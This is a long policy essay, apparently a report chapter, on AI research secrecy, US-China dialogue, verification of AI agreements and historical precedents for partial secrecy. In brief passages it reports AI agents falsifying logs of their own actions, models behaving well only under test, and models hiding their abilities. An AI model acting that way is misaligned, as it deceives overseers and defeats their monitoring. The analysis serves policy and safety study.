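Neither kind of rule would have stopped Xiaoqing Zheng, an American citizen at General Electric who e-mailed himself turbine secrets hidden in a digital picture of a sunset. A jury convicted him in 2022 of conspiring to commit economic espionage for China. Anthony Levandowski, a French-American engineer, took self-driving car files from Google before joining Uber, a rival American company. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft in 2020, and Trump pardoned him the following year.

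These few cases show how the thefts worked, but they can't show which nationality steals most, because investigators find the thefts they look for and the best thieves may never be caught. Ding and Levandowski copied large numbers of files they had permission to open. A company that limited bulk copying, or required two people to approve access to its most valuable files, could stop an American as well as a foreigner.

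The choice also depends on what a thief could take. Suppose a laboratory of 1,000 researchers would lose 510 under the middle assumption above, and two of those 510 would otherwise have stolen something. The laboratory would have excluded 508 honest people to stop two thieves. That would do far more harm than good if the thieves wanted a training method that a rival would find in four months. It might be worthwhile if they could take the weights of a model capable of disabling power grids, but only if less drastic controls that apply to everyone had failed.

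### The China Initiative

The United States has already tried a security programme focused on one country, the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage. By December 2021, MIT Technology Review had identified 77 cases against about 150 people, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, and about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. The conviction rate was low partly because some defendants were hackers in China, whom American courts could not try, and other cases were still open.

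Prosecutors increasingly accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs or grants rather than of stealing anything. In 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, an American-born chemist at Harvard, of tax offences and of lying about his part in a Chinese talent programme. He later took a post at a Chinese university. In February 2022 the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, the programme under which it had brought these cases. Its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said he had found no sign of bias, but that the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias.

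Several studies have tried to measure the effect on science:

- Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) reported a survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent. Some 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Frightened people may have been likelier to respond, and thinking about leaving is not leaving.
- Related work, summarized by a Stanford research centre in 2024, used the addresses on scientific papers to track moves. Departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 per cent after the programme began, and two thirds of those leaving went to China. The pandemic and better jobs in China could explain part of the increase.
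- Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, compared changes among ethnically Chinese researchers with changes among others. Chinese students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019, and those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay. Anti-Chinese sentiment appeared to lower the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by between 2 and 6 per cent.
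- Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) studied related investigations by the National Institutes of Health, using publications by more than 113,000 scientists. Those with Chinese collaborators became less productive than those with collaborators in other countries, particularly when the researchers took citations into account.

The last two studies provide the best evidence because they have comparison groups, though neither can separate the effect of the prosecutions from that of everything else that worsened relations in those years. A loss of 2 to 6 per cent is modest for any one scientist, but it affected people nobody had accused of anything. None of the studies measured how many thefts the programme deterred, so they cannot show whether it did more good than harm.

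None of them was about AI in particular either, and the effect may be weaker in AI. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 were still working at such institutions. High pay and powerful computers may have outweighed the fear. But driving out even one person can harm the country that does it. In 1950 the US government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because it suspected him of being a Communist. Five years later it let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's missiles.

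### What safety researchers can still discuss

Scientists from both countries still meet unofficially. The best-known series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought together Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell with Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao. It began in Britain in October 2023 and continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai over the next two years.

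Participants at the Beijing meeting in March 2024 listed "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying or improving themselves without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice, participants called on governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. Neither statement is binding. Two months after the Beijing meeting, the Chinese company Zhipu joined Western developers in signing voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, but there is no evidence that it signed because of the red lines.

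In April 2025, a meeting in Singapore drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It also identifies areas where even rivals have an interest in sharing results. The value of this list of topics depends on whether anyone funds and carries out the research.

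Researchers from different countries can freely discuss anything already published, including METR's findings on the Hugging Face break-in and the open-weight models that DeepSeek and Alibaba release. An American can test a Chinese open model without anyone having to travel. But researchers may not share classified results, and those who work for a company need its consent to reveal unpublished methods. They may also need an export licence if the technology is controlled.

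*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that verification methods and shared safety protocols are the most suitable topics for cooperation, because work on them is less likely to make a rival's models more capable or to expose sensitive information. Detailed tests of dangerous abilities are harder to share, since they can show a rival how to produce those abilities.

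An American company might find that an unreleased model behaves well only when it detects a test. Its researchers could describe the general problem in Singapore if their employer agreed. To help a Chinese developer look for the same behaviour, they might need to share the prompts that revealed it, parts of the model's reasoning and details of the training that preceded it. The company could refuse to share this material, and the US government could require a licence for it or classify the government's own tests of the model. The Chinese engineer who most needed to see the material might also not get permission to travel.

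## Can states verify an AI agreement if the research is secret?

Any agreement to limit AI depends on verifying that the parties keep their promises, and secrecy makes this harder. If an American company can't show a Chinese engineer how its model behaved in training, an inspector from a rival government will have even more trouble finding out. But a government would be unwise to open everything, because inspectors who saw enough to be certain of compliance could take home the methods that gave the country its lead.

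### Too little to trust, too much to show

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states usually refuse to limit their weapons because inspections thorough enough to detect cheating may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit. Under this transparency-security trade-off, an inspector who searches a base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, but the paper describes this explanation as incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

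In their model, one state may secretly build a weapon while another watches. In each period the secret work succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher still detects the attempt with probability τ, which measures transparency. Leaving out the discount for later payoffs, the first state will keep its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − *k*

Here S is the reward for complying, which the state loses if the watcher catches it cheating. G is the gain from having the weapon, compared with being punished without it, and *k* is the cost of the secret work. With invented values of λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 39 and *k* = 1, transparency has to be at least 0.6.

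Now suppose that the inspected state's loss from exposure is 20 times the level of transparency. At 0.6 it loses 12 from a deal worth 10, so it refuses. It could accept transparency of at most 0.5, which is too little to deter cheating. If engineers invent a way of checking that exposes half as much, the state loses only 6 at 0.6 and the deal goes ahead. The example simplifies the model, in which exposure rules out a deal by tempting the watcher to attack or build more weapons itself. Both imply that if inspection exposed nothing useful, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two sides could agree on more inspection.

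Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive UN inspections, because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This fear had some basis, since newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of those years limited large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

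The arms races in these periods account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, but the trade-off may not have caused all of it. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and a government that never wanted a deal can use the fear of spies as an excuse.

An AI agreement seems likely to be especially hard to verify, because it would need extensive inspection that could expose secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that states need more inspection when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and that inspection exposes more when the technology is closely tied to the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Both conditions hold for a large data centre. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a military model the next, and the building may also hold the company's most valuable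 model weights. Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily help, because it can also improve espionage, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out.

### What an inspector would have to see

Suppose two governments agree to limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. An inspector would want to check five things.

| What to check | What classification could close | What might replace it |
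|---|---|---|
| Chips: how many there are and where | Inventories at military and intelligence sites | Sales records, serial numbers, seals |
| Power: how much each site uses | Exact readings at secret sites | Satellite images of cooling equipment and power lines |
| Workloads: training a model or running one | Records of any classified job | Sensors on network cables, sealed logs |
| Code and training methods | Almost everything, under a born-secret law | Checks inside a computer that reveals only the result |
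| Test results: what the model can do | Cyber results, which the US government already classifies | An agreed test that reveals only pass or fail |

Classifying research would mostly not affect the first two rows of the table. Thousands of chips need a large building and a lot of electricity, which a government can't hide by classifying documents. Outsiders already use satellite images and planning records to track the construction of big data centres.

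The third row is harder. Training a large model traditionally requires thousands of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas answering customers' questions can be split among small groups of chips. An inspector could therefore learn a lot about which one the chips are doing from the traffic between them, without reading any of it. But companies now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding its successes, and from outside, those attempts look much like ordinary use.

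The cap is also ineffective without the last two rows, because a developer with a training method that needs less computing could get round it, as with a computing threshold in a secrecy law. If one government classified such a method, its rival would draw the wrong conclusion even from an accurate count of chips. The governments could lower the cap as methods improved, but they would first have to tell each other about the improvements.

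Classification would also add a legal obstacle. An American engineer who answered without permission a foreign inspector's question about classified work could go to prison. The President could authorize such answers in advance, but officials would have to decide which ones to allow, and they tend to be cautious about releasing information.

### The plans of 1946

Governments faced a similar problem with atomic energy in 1946. That March, consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, relying on Oppenheimer for much of the technical thinking, wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for a committee under Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State. It concluded that inspectors alone could not police national atomic programmes, because a plant that made fuel for peaceful use could also make material for bombs, and inspectors would have to judge its owners' intentions. The consultants also doubted that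 good scientists would want a job spent looking for other people's violations.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Any other uranium mining would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also do its own research, so that its staff knew as much as anyone who might try to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the plan would have reduced how much inspectors had to find out about each country. The United States would release its secrets in stages, beginning with what other governments needed to understand the plan.

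The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. His version added punishments that no great power could veto, and it required the United States to give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the bombs before setting up controls. In December the UN's atomic commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

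Secrecy on both sides contributed to the failure. Inspectors travelling around the Soviet Union would have discovered its bomb project and how badly the war had weakened the country. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act became law in August, after a spy scare had hardened opinion in Congress. The act forbade exchanging information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Other governments therefore had to accept the safeguards before they could learn much about the industry they would be giving up. Groves's forecast of a long monopoly, which rested on his secret uranium purchases, also gave American leaders less reason to compromise.

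Secrecy made the Baruch Plan harder to accept, but more openness alone would probably not have saved it. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and probably would not have stopped it in return for American scientific papers. The two governments also disagreed about the veto and about who should disarm first, and the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific during the talks. Technical ignorance was not the main obstacle, since a scientific committee that included Soviet and Polish members agreed in September 1946 that nothing in the available facts showed effective control to be technically impossible.

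### Checking a weapon without seeing it

Later negotiators found ways to check some facts while keeping others secret. The simplest is to declassify only the fact the other side needs. In May 2010 the US government announced that its stockpile had contained 5,113 nuclear warheads the previous September, a number it had normally kept secret. This helped other governments judge American promises to disarm without revealing how to build a warhead. Under New START, a US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape.

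Some questions require a measurement whose details would reveal a design. Engineers handle these with an information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and shows only whether the object passes. In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated one to Russian visitors at Los Alamos. Instruments measured a plutonium component inside a closed container. Instead of the readings, the visitors saw lights that showed whether the component met agreed conditions, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium.

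The host fears that such a device will secretly record the measurements, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged the lights. The host can build several identical copies, let the inspector choose one at random to use, and let the inspector take another apart. This reduces the risk of cheating but does not remove it, since both sides still have to understand complicated electronics.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to check a warhead without ever recording the secret. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing why. The inspector fires neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 3,000 neutrons reach one detector. The host secretly loads that detector with 2,000 counts beforehand, and both sides agree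 that the total should be 5,000. The inspector learns nothing new when a genuine warhead produces that total, while a fake will generally produce a different one.

The host could load the detectors to suit a fake, so the inspector also tests a warhead known to be real and randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on each warhead. In 2016 a team from Princeton and Yale showed that a version of this method worked on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes. No treaty has used the method, and inspectors would still need one warhead they knew to be genuine, perhaps taken at random from a missile on duty.

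Chemical arms control relies more on rules for inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. Under a procedure called managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical analysis to whether a sample contains any chemicals on the treaty's lists. If the host keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in some other way.

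International inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so companies can evidently protect trade secrets with outsiders on site. The treaty's short-notice inspections are much less proven, because no member requested one in its first 25 years. The 1998 US law implementing the treaty lets the President refuse an inspection on security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. If other members copied those exceptions, a member that was cheating could use them too.

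### Which AI methods work

Several proposals for AI apply the same ideas to computation. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training, a short number calculated from the model's weights that doesn't reveal them. The developer keeps a full record of the training run. An inspector later uses that record to rerun randomly chosen parts of the training on a trusted computer and see whether they produce the stored fingerprints.

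The inspector needs to repeat only a little of the work. If a developer falsified 5 per cent of its record, checking 60 random segments would give about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one false segment. The checks could run inside a sealed computer that reports only whether the fingerprints match, so the inspector would never see the code. In the example above, this sort of invention halves exposure.

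Researchers have demonstrated parts of such a system:

- **Training records.** Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud (2023) tested ways of checking which data went into a model, using small language models.
- **Proofs about answers.** In 2024 the developers of a system called zkLLM proved mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a particular model had produced a particular output. With 13 billion parameters, the proof took just under 15 minutes.
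- **Sealed tests.** The non-profit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on a trial in which neither the model's owner nor the tester had to show its material to the other. They used GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in.
- **Location.** In December 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said it had built optional software that could help show which country a chip was in.

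Most of these results involve small models or owners who want to cooperate. Nvidia's recent chips can also produce a signed statement about the software they are running, which works well when the owner is honest. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat such protections with less than $1,000 of equipment. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and used them to undermine Nvidia's protection as well. A government trying to cheat would have that access to all its own servers.

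*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends combining several independent checks, including features built into chips, separate devices attached to the chips, and human sources such as whistleblowers. A state that cheated would have to defeat all of them at once. But Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies still need to be built or tested against serious attack. No government is publicly known to have used any of these methods to check a rival's frontier training run.

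US export policy may also limit verification methods that depend on the chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few because it was trying to develop its own chips. American inspectors could not rely on Nvidia's software to check Chinese chips, and Chinese inspectors would have good reason to suspect Nvidia's chips. The two governments could avoid this problem by building and examining devices together, but they would have to let their engineers meet.

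AI agents add a difficulty that nuclear inspectors never had. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. A government could unknowingly give an inspector false logs from its own data centre. Sensors that the agents can't reach would help, whether or not anyone meant to cheat.

### A treaty that limits research

The most detailed published plan comes from MIRI, which wants to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The ban would have applied to DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴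 operations to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

The treaty also restricts research, because better training methods would let hidden chips produce a capable model sooner. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 16 hidden chips running at half that speed would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. With a method that cut the computation needed for training to a third, they could build an equally capable model in about eight months. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit work on more efficient training, along with research that could defeat the treaty's monitoring. Inspectors would enforce these limits through interviews, whistleblowers and other sources.

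Verifying limits on research is much harder than counting chips, because a new training method may fit on a few pages or in someone's memory. Inspectors would have to understand frontier research well enough to recognize a forbidden idea, and would need to question the people most likely to have one. They would gradually collect every developer's algorithmic secrets. The treaty would also restrict research into evading the monitoring, for instance by training a model on small groups of chips in many places. But someone would have to continue that research to know whether inspectors could still detect evasion.

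An exception for approved researchers would solve part of the problem, but they would have to work in considerable secrecy, and each government would wonder what the other's researchers were really doing. Mixed teams could reduce that suspicion. They would also give each country's experts a close look at the other's knowledge.

Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information, but accept this because they think the alternative may be human extinction. A worldwide halt would also make leaks less harmful than they are during a race, since a country that learned a rival's training method could not legally use it at scale. But the method would become valuable again if the treaty collapsed, so a government that thought this likely would want to keep its secrets from the start. Scher and colleagues also say the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

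### When secrecy helps negotiators

Secrecy can also make agreement easier. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson describes how rivals sometimes keep each other's secrets to avoid a larger conflict. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones during the Korean War. American officials knew but said nothing, because the news could have created pressure to widen the war. President Kennedy's secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey helped end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. He might not have made that offer in public, where allies and opponents could have accused him of giving in.

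Allison Carnegie and Carson make a related argument about verification in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). A government that catches another cheating may keep quiet because the evidence would reveal a spy or what a satellite can see. It will share more if it can give the evidence to an international body that protects secrets. In 1993, for example, the United States let the International Atomic Energy Agency show its governing board satellite photographs of a suspected nuclear waste site in North Korea. An AI inspectorate would probably also need to be able to receive intelligence and keep it secret, since a tip about a hidden data centre is likely to come from an intelligence agency.

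Neither argument supports classifying AI research in general. In Carson's Korean example, both governments knew the fact they were hiding from everyone else, whereas a secret training method is hidden from the other party to the agreement. Carnegie and Carson's argument does support confidential inspection reports, but confidentiality also makes abuse harder to notice, as the American eavesdropping in Iraq showed. An inspectorate could reduce that risk by publishing whom it inspected, when, and whether it got the access it asked for, while keeping the technical findings private.

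### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have begun talking about AI risks without trying to verify anything. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led a first round of talks in the United States in September 2026, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. China's state news agency, Xinhua, called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

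When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each government would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the trigger could be an agent getting into computers in either country without authorization. He said both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report such incidents to them. He also thought that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the governments protected sensitive information.

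Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

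The military promise would be extremely hard to verify. An inspector would have to see the software that commanders use in a war, which is among the last things either country would show. Even after seeing it, the inspector could not tell whether a human who approves a machine's recommendation in five seconds has made a decision. The promise may still influence how each country writes its own military rules, but neither can safely rely on the other to keep it.

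Another proposal from the talks, to share advice on testing models, is more practical. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. General advice would be easy to exchange, but American officials could not share the government's classified tests of how well models attack computers without declassifying them or getting special permission. The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November 27. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

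The incident channel could run into the same restriction in an emergency. Suppose an American company's agents accidentally break into a Chinese electricity network. To convince Beijing that this is not an attack, American officials might have to explain which model is responsible, how it got in and how to stop it, and some of those facts could be classified. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Washington and Beijing could go further and agree in advance on a few facts that officials may release at once, such as the network addresses the agents are using and whether the company has shut them down.

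## Can dangerous knowledge be protected without closing the whole field?

If the United States and China agreed on a few facts that officials could release in an emergency, everything else would stay secret by default. Governments have tried the reverse in optics, cryptography, flu virus research and fusion energy, guarding a few things and leaving the rest of the field open, with mixed results.

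### The San Diego conference and the policy of 1985

In August 1982 the Defense Department stopped researchers at the last minute from presenting about 100 unclassified papers at the annual symposium of the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers in San Diego. An official said that the papers contained sensitive data and that Soviet scientists were attending, according to IEEE Spectrum's *News from Washington* (1982). Other counts range from just over 90 to nearly 150 papers. Officials ordered Hajime Sakai, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Massachusetts, not to present two papers, according to Ackland and Atlas in *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*. Sakai said that everything in them came from open literature or his own team's experiment. By early 1983 officials seemed ready to let many of the withdrawn papers appear in print.

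A panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, was already studying such conflicts. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson Report, concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology but very little of it through open science. The panel wanted high walls around narrow areas. It would have left university research unrestricted unless the technology met all of these conditions:

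- It is developing quickly, and little time passes between basic research and application.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and concerns production techniques.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit from it in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

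With China in place of the Soviet Union, the cheaper training method imagined earlier would meet most of these conditions. It would probably fail the one about sources, because Chinese developers find many such methods themselves.

Even where every condition held, the panel preferred light restrictions to classification for most such work. The government could keep people from certain countries off a project and ask to see papers when researchers submitted them to a journal. Officials would have 60 days to request changes but could not require them.

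In April 1985 the Pentagon restricted about 30 more papers at the same society's meeting in Washington, and allowed some authors to speak only if the organizers kept foreign citizens out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark*. The authors had accepted review before publication as a condition of their grants. But universities could refuse such terms, and in 1984 the presidents of Stanford, MIT and Caltech had warned that they would turn down unclassified work if the Pentagon could block its publication.

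NSDD-189, the September 1985 directive described earlier, was simpler than the panel's scheme because it largely abolished the middle category of light restrictions for federally funded fundamental research. *Militarily Critical Technologies List* describes a Defense Department directive of the period that required researchers on contracts for such research only to send the department their papers when they submitted them to journals.

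The middle category later returned through contract clauses. In 2004 two university associations reported 138 cases at 20 institutions in which sponsors had tried to restrict publication or the use of foreign staff.

### Cryptographers who sent their papers to the NSA

In the late 1970s academics began publishing strong methods of encryption, which until then had been developed largely by the NSA. In 1978 the government placed a secrecy order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and lifted it after protests. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then asked for a compromise. In 1981 a committee called the Public Cryptography Study Group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could request changes, but authors could refuse them. Davida, a member of the committee, dissented. Science for Peace, a Canadian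 group, later cited the arrangement as an example of how scientists might come to censor themselves.

The agency asked for few changes, and academic cryptography flourished. A case in 1989 showed the weakness of a voluntary system. Xerox agreed not to publish a paper on new ciphers because the agency objected, but a reviewer passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. The government took no action against him.

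A different secret lasted much longer, some 16 years. In the 1970s, IBM engineers designing a cipher for the US government discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened their design against it and, at the NSA's request, told nobody why. Two Israeli academics published the attack around 1990. Users of IBM's cipher had been safe from it all along, but FEAL, a cipher published by a Japanese company in 1987, was very weak against it because FEAL's designers had never heard of the attack.

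IBM's silence is probably the closest historical parallel to a secret AI safety finding. A company that discovers a flaw can repair its own model and withhold the explanation, but other developers will keep building the flaw into theirs. The argument for IBM's silence was that foreign governments also used weak ciphers, which the NSA wanted to read. Someone who wants rivals' AI systems to be safe has no such reason to keep quiet.

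### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, recommended that journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not compel anyone, but *Science* and *Nature* agreed to wait, provided the government found a way to give the full papers to people who needed them for public health.

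The government never managed to share the details with only selected recipients. Somebody would have had to choose those recipients in many countries and stop them from passing the details on. Export rules made this harder because they exempt research that scientists publish openly, but not research they share with a selected few. Flu experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured eventually publishing the research in full, partly because countries with infected poultry needed to know which mutations to watch for.

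The board reconsidered in March, after reading revised papers and hearing a classified briefing. It unanimously approved Kawaoka's paper and approved Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

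Nobody is publicly known to have misused the papers, though this proves little about whether publishing them was wise. The case shows that withholding details from a paper only works if there is already a safe way to share them with the people who need them, and that it is awkward to decide about secrecy after the experiment is done. In March 2012, the US government introduced a policy for reviewing certain kinds of federally funded work on 15 dangerous microbes and toxins early enough for an agency to change the project or decline to fund it.

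### Why governments could open fusion

In the early 1950s, American, British and Soviet scientists began secret work on generating power by fusing hydrogen. In 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov surprised a British audience by describing his country's research. Two years later, around the time of a United Nations conference in Geneva, all three governments released their work on confining hot gas with magnets.

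A decade later, the Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich reported that a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak had reached about 10 million degrees, much better than Western machines. Many Western physicists doubted the result because his team had inferred the temperature indirectly, so he invited a British team to check it. In 1969 the British team took about five tonnes of equipment to Moscow, fired a laser through the gas and calculated the temperature from the scattered light. They confirmed the Soviet result, and Princeton converted its main machine into a tokamak within about a year. If the research had still been secret, American scientists might have spent years longer on a worse design.

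Governments could open research on fusion reactors because it revealed little about bombs. A tokamak holds gas far thinner than air, whereas a hydrogen bomb compresses its fuel with the energy of an atomic explosion, so a physicist can explain a tokamak without describing a bomb. Also, nobody had a working fusion reactor, and no government had a lead worth protecting.

Laser fusion is an exception. It compresses tiny pellets of fuel, using some of the same physics as a hydrogen bomb, and the United States kept important parts of it secret until the 1990s. In 1976 the Soviet physicist Leonid Rudakov lectured at American laboratories on related work. US officials then treated what he had told their scientists as classified, even though the Soviet government already knew it.

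AI safety research includes both kinds of work. Researchers can fairly easily describe how supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages without revealing how the agents were trained. The imaginary paper on detecting deception is closer to laser fusion, because its measurements also show how to train a model more cheaply.

### Guarding weights and a few test items

The narrowest proposal for AI is to protect model weights, along with test items that would directly help someone build a weapon or attack a computer. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the government should take responsibility for the security of frontier companies rather than leave it to them as a business decision. The government could protect weights this way without controlling any papers.

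This design handles the overlap between safety and capability well. Weights are files, so a guard can tell whether something is on the protected list, and researchers could publish the whole paper on deception. Rivals would learn from it how to cut training costs by a fifth, which equals a little over two months of ordinary progress on the trend that Aschenbrenner uses. Researchers could publish the pathogen test's scores, but would have to withhold its answers and some of its questions. The design would also let the researcher publish her much larger saving, which is its main drawback for anyone who wants to preserve a lead or slow AI down.

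Restrictions meant to cover only dangerous knowledge could expand to cover more. An official who sets out to protect a model's weights soon has a reason to control its answers too, because a rival can train another model on them. The Commerce Department did something close to this in June 2026, when it treated use of Anthropic's models as an export. The phrase "weapon-relevant" could also be interpreted broadly, since nearly every improvement in a model's programming ability also helps it attack computers. A law could limit this expansion by listing the protected items, such as working attack code and laboratory instructions, instead of protecting anything "relevant" to a weapon.

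### Public thresholds and hazard levels

Export rules have long combined public limits with secret analysis. De Mooy points out that the government published the encryption key lengths that triggered controls but kept its assessment methods classified. She wants AI developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model.

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would similarly require developers to submit any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Energy Department, which would use some classified tests. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the department could propose a new definition of which models are covered, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. That would stop officials from quietly extending the requirement to more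 models, but also from quickly lowering the threshold as training became cheaper.

A public threshold can also do lasting damage if officials set it badly. To satisfy export limits in the 1990s, American companies weakened the encryption in products they sold abroad. Software continued to support the weak encryption long after the limits ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make modern browsers use it.

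Thresholds determine which models officials examine, so they do not by themselves restrict the publication of any paper. The overlap problem still applies to the test results. If a secret test shows that a model hides its abilities, other developers need that finding, but they cannot learn it from a public threshold.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026 that is not in force, would replace a single threshold with a scale of hazard levels, each with its own safeguards. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The federal standards agency NIST would develop it with the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies, and publish it within six months. Federal examiners inside AI companies would have full access to facilities and models.

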